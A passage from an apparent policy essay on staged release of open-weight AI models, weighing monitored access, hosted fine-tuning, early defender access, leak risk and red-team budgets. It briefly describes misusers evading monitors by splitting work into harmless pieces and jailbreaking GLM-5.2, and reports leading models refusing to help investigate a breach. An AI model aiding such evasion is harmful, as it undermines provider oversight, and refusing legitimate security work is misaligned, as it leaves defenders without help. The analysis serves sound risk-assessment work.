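Hosted access can include people whom vetting excludes, and if misuse is worse than expected, the provider can still decide not to publish the weights. Thinking Machines therefore proposes giving the public monitored access first, to look for patterns of misuse that may appear once the controls are removed. It also proposes a stage of hosted fine-tuning. It accepts that this allows worse misuse than ordinary hosted access, but argues that it is still less risky than a public download. Thinking Machines runs a fine-tuning service called Tinker, so it has a commercial interest in the idea.

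Casper and colleagues add that a developer using hosted fine-tuning as a step towards release will typically not want to restrict training data, because it wants to see realistic misuse. Malicious users would then have little or no reason to disguise harmful data. Thinking Machines, by contrast, lists the provider's ability to maintain guardrails as an advantage of hosting. A provider has to choose between these benefits to some extent. If it blocks harmful training, it sees the attempt but not what the person would have done next. To learn more, it has to allow the training and so help someone misuse its model. That might be tolerable when the result is a chatbot that insults people, but not when it is one that helps make a weapon.

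The claim that malicious users would have little reason to hide is also too strong. Besides wanting to get past a filter, they may fear losing their account or being reported to the police, and those who want the weights have a reason to behave until the developer publishes them. Some of the hackers Anthropic caught had split their work into harmless-looking pieces.

Others will stay away. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) cites a security consultant who said hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could jailbreak GLM-5.2. They can run that model without a provider watching, so they have little reason to try a monitored one, especially if its weights will be public in two weeks. A long stage with no promised release date would make waiting less attractive but would also be harder on legitimate users.

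Suppose a provider confirms two cases of misuse among 100,000 users. There are about four people who would misuse the weights if the provider detects half of them, but about 40 if it detects only 5% because most wait or hide. The provider can partly test its detection rate by having red-teamers pose as misusers and counting how many its monitors catch, but it has no similar way to count would-be misusers who never opened an account.

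The users of a hosted model also differ from the people who would run the weights. KIberblick puts the minimum for running GLM-5.3 at 217 GB, so many hosted users could not run a copy at home. But other companies may offer the model cheaply after its release, with weaker monitoring or none. Monitored access is therefore a flawed measure of future misuse, but it is much better than a research-only stage because it includes at least some of the people who might later misuse the model.

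### Time for defenders

A developer might reasonably delay release even if it learned almost nothing about public misuse, because defenders could use the time. Thinking Machines compares this to telling a software company about a flaw before telling the public. In April 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 partners early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional hacking ability. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 22 May the company and its partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws in important software.

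Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it. The Cloud Security Alliance reports that Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 findings to open-source maintainers by that date, and that 97 of those findings had confirmed patches. Resilient Cyber's *The receipts are in* adds that patches for serious flaws took two weeks on average, and that some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. That average can include only the 75 of 530 serious flaws that maintainers had patched, so the typical serious flaw probably takes longer to fix.

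Two weeks is a short head start for software maintainers. According to noze's *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai's public register listed 2,436 flaws on 18 August, ten days before the weights came out, and 2,383 of them were still under embargo. Fixes for some may already have been on the way, but maintainers had little time to fix the rest.

Anthropic gave its partners hosted access, and Z.ai let its security partners use GLM-5.3 in controlled environments, so neither company needed to give defenders the weights. The defenders' head start is therefore a good argument for early access, but a weaker one for giving them the weights.

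### When a head start is worth the delay

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, uses a mathematical model to compare four policies: permanent control, early access for defenders followed by public release, immediate release with safeguards, and immediate release with minimal restrictions. Commey starts by observing that withholding an AI model delays only people who cannot get something similar elsewhere. A state agency may be able to steal or buy a substitute before a volunteer who maintains free software can get one, in which case withholding delays the volunteer more than the agency.

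Early access gives defenders an exclusive head start only if they put protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the weights become public. In Commey's model the chance of this is:

μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Here μ is the yearly rate at which the chosen defenders deploy protection, λ is the yearly rate at which sophisticated adversaries obtain a substitute, and τ is the length of the window in years. Commey's baseline values are 2.5 for μ and 0.95 for λ, so defenders take about five months on average and adversaries about a year. With these values, a two-week window succeeds 9% of the time, a three-month window 42% and a one-year window 70%. But if defenders are slow (μ = 0.5) and adversaries are fast (λ = 4), a one-year window succeeds only 11% of the time, and an unlimited window would barely improve that.

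With the baseline inputs, early access for defenders produces the best overall result, slightly ahead of immediate release with safeguards. But the inputs are illustrative, and the ranking depends heavily on them. Across 2,048 combinations of inputs, early access is best in 31% and immediate release with safeguards in 44%, though Commey says these percentages should not be read as probabilities. Permanent control is best in 2.5% of the combinations where casual misuse is in the lowest quarter of its range, and in 38% of those where it is in the highest quarter. So a developer that wants the stage only to gain time still needs some idea of how much misuse to expect.

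The model also assumes that the developer keeps to its announced date, that a substitute is either adequate or useless, and that adversaries and defenders find substitutes independently at steady rates. A rival's release of a strong open-weight model would break the last assumption, because both sides would get it on the same day. Commey also does not model leaks by the chosen recipients, which could end the head start early.

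### More recipients, more leaks

The developer learns less from each additional team, while the risk of a leak keeps growing. Suppose each team independently has a 30% chance of finding a particular weakness and a 0.5% chance of leaking the weights. Ten teams would have a 97% chance of finding the weakness and a 5% chance of a leak. A hundred teams would be almost certain to find it, but the chance of a leak would rise to 39%. These figures are invented, but LLaMA leaked within a week, so a developer should not assume the true risk is negligible.

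If a developer would have published the weights anyway, a leak takes away some of its time to prepare. A leak does far more harm if the researchers' findings would have persuaded the developer never to publish. Casper and colleagues discuss splitting a model, so that recipients run part of it while the rest stays on the developer's server. However, attackers can easily reconstruct small missing parts, and researchers do not yet know how hard it would be to reconstruct larger parts of a big model.

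Keeping the group small has drawbacks. Axios reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach of its systems after leading American models had refused to help. If Z.ai had given the model only to chosen partners, Hugging Face might not have been among them. Vetting by publications and university addresses also excludes independent researchers, some of whom may be closer than professors to real attackers in their skills and working habits. A developer could include these researchers without giving out more copies of the weights by letting them work on its own machines.

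### One budget and three options

Suppose a developer has $2 million to spend before deciding whether to publish a model's weights, and each programme in the table would use all of it. All the figures are illustrative.

| Programme | Question it answers | Illustrative result | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 expert testers in ten teams, with the weights | What can the model do at its worst, and how easily do its safeguards come off? | A 97% chance that at least one team finds a given weakness, if each has a 30% chance | Whether novices could do the same, and how many people would try |
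| A trial with 200 novices, half of them using the model | How much does the model help unskilled people? | Roughly a 65% chance of detecting a rise in success from 5% to 15%, but only 25% for a rise from 5% to 10% | Help for experts, longer efforts, and how many people would try |
| Three months of monitored access for 100,000 unvetted users | How often do people misuse the model when they know the provider can see them, and for what? | An average of 1.5 confirmed cases, if 1 in 10,000 would misuse it, 70% of those stay away and the provider catches half the rest | People who wait or hide, and what an altered copy could do |

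If the model is much more capable than anything people can already download, the developer should start with the experts, because a single serious finding could stop the release. It doesn't need to hire all 50, since five teams would still have an 83% chance of finding the weakness. The money saved could pay for about six weeks of monitored access. With half as many users, the provider would have about a 53% chance of confirming at least one case of misuse.

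The novice trial makes more sense when experts have already shown that the model has a dangerous capability and the decision depends on whether untrained people could use it. Even with 200 participants, the trial would miss a doubling of their success rate about three times out of four. A developer worried about an effect of that size would need a larger trial or a longer delay.
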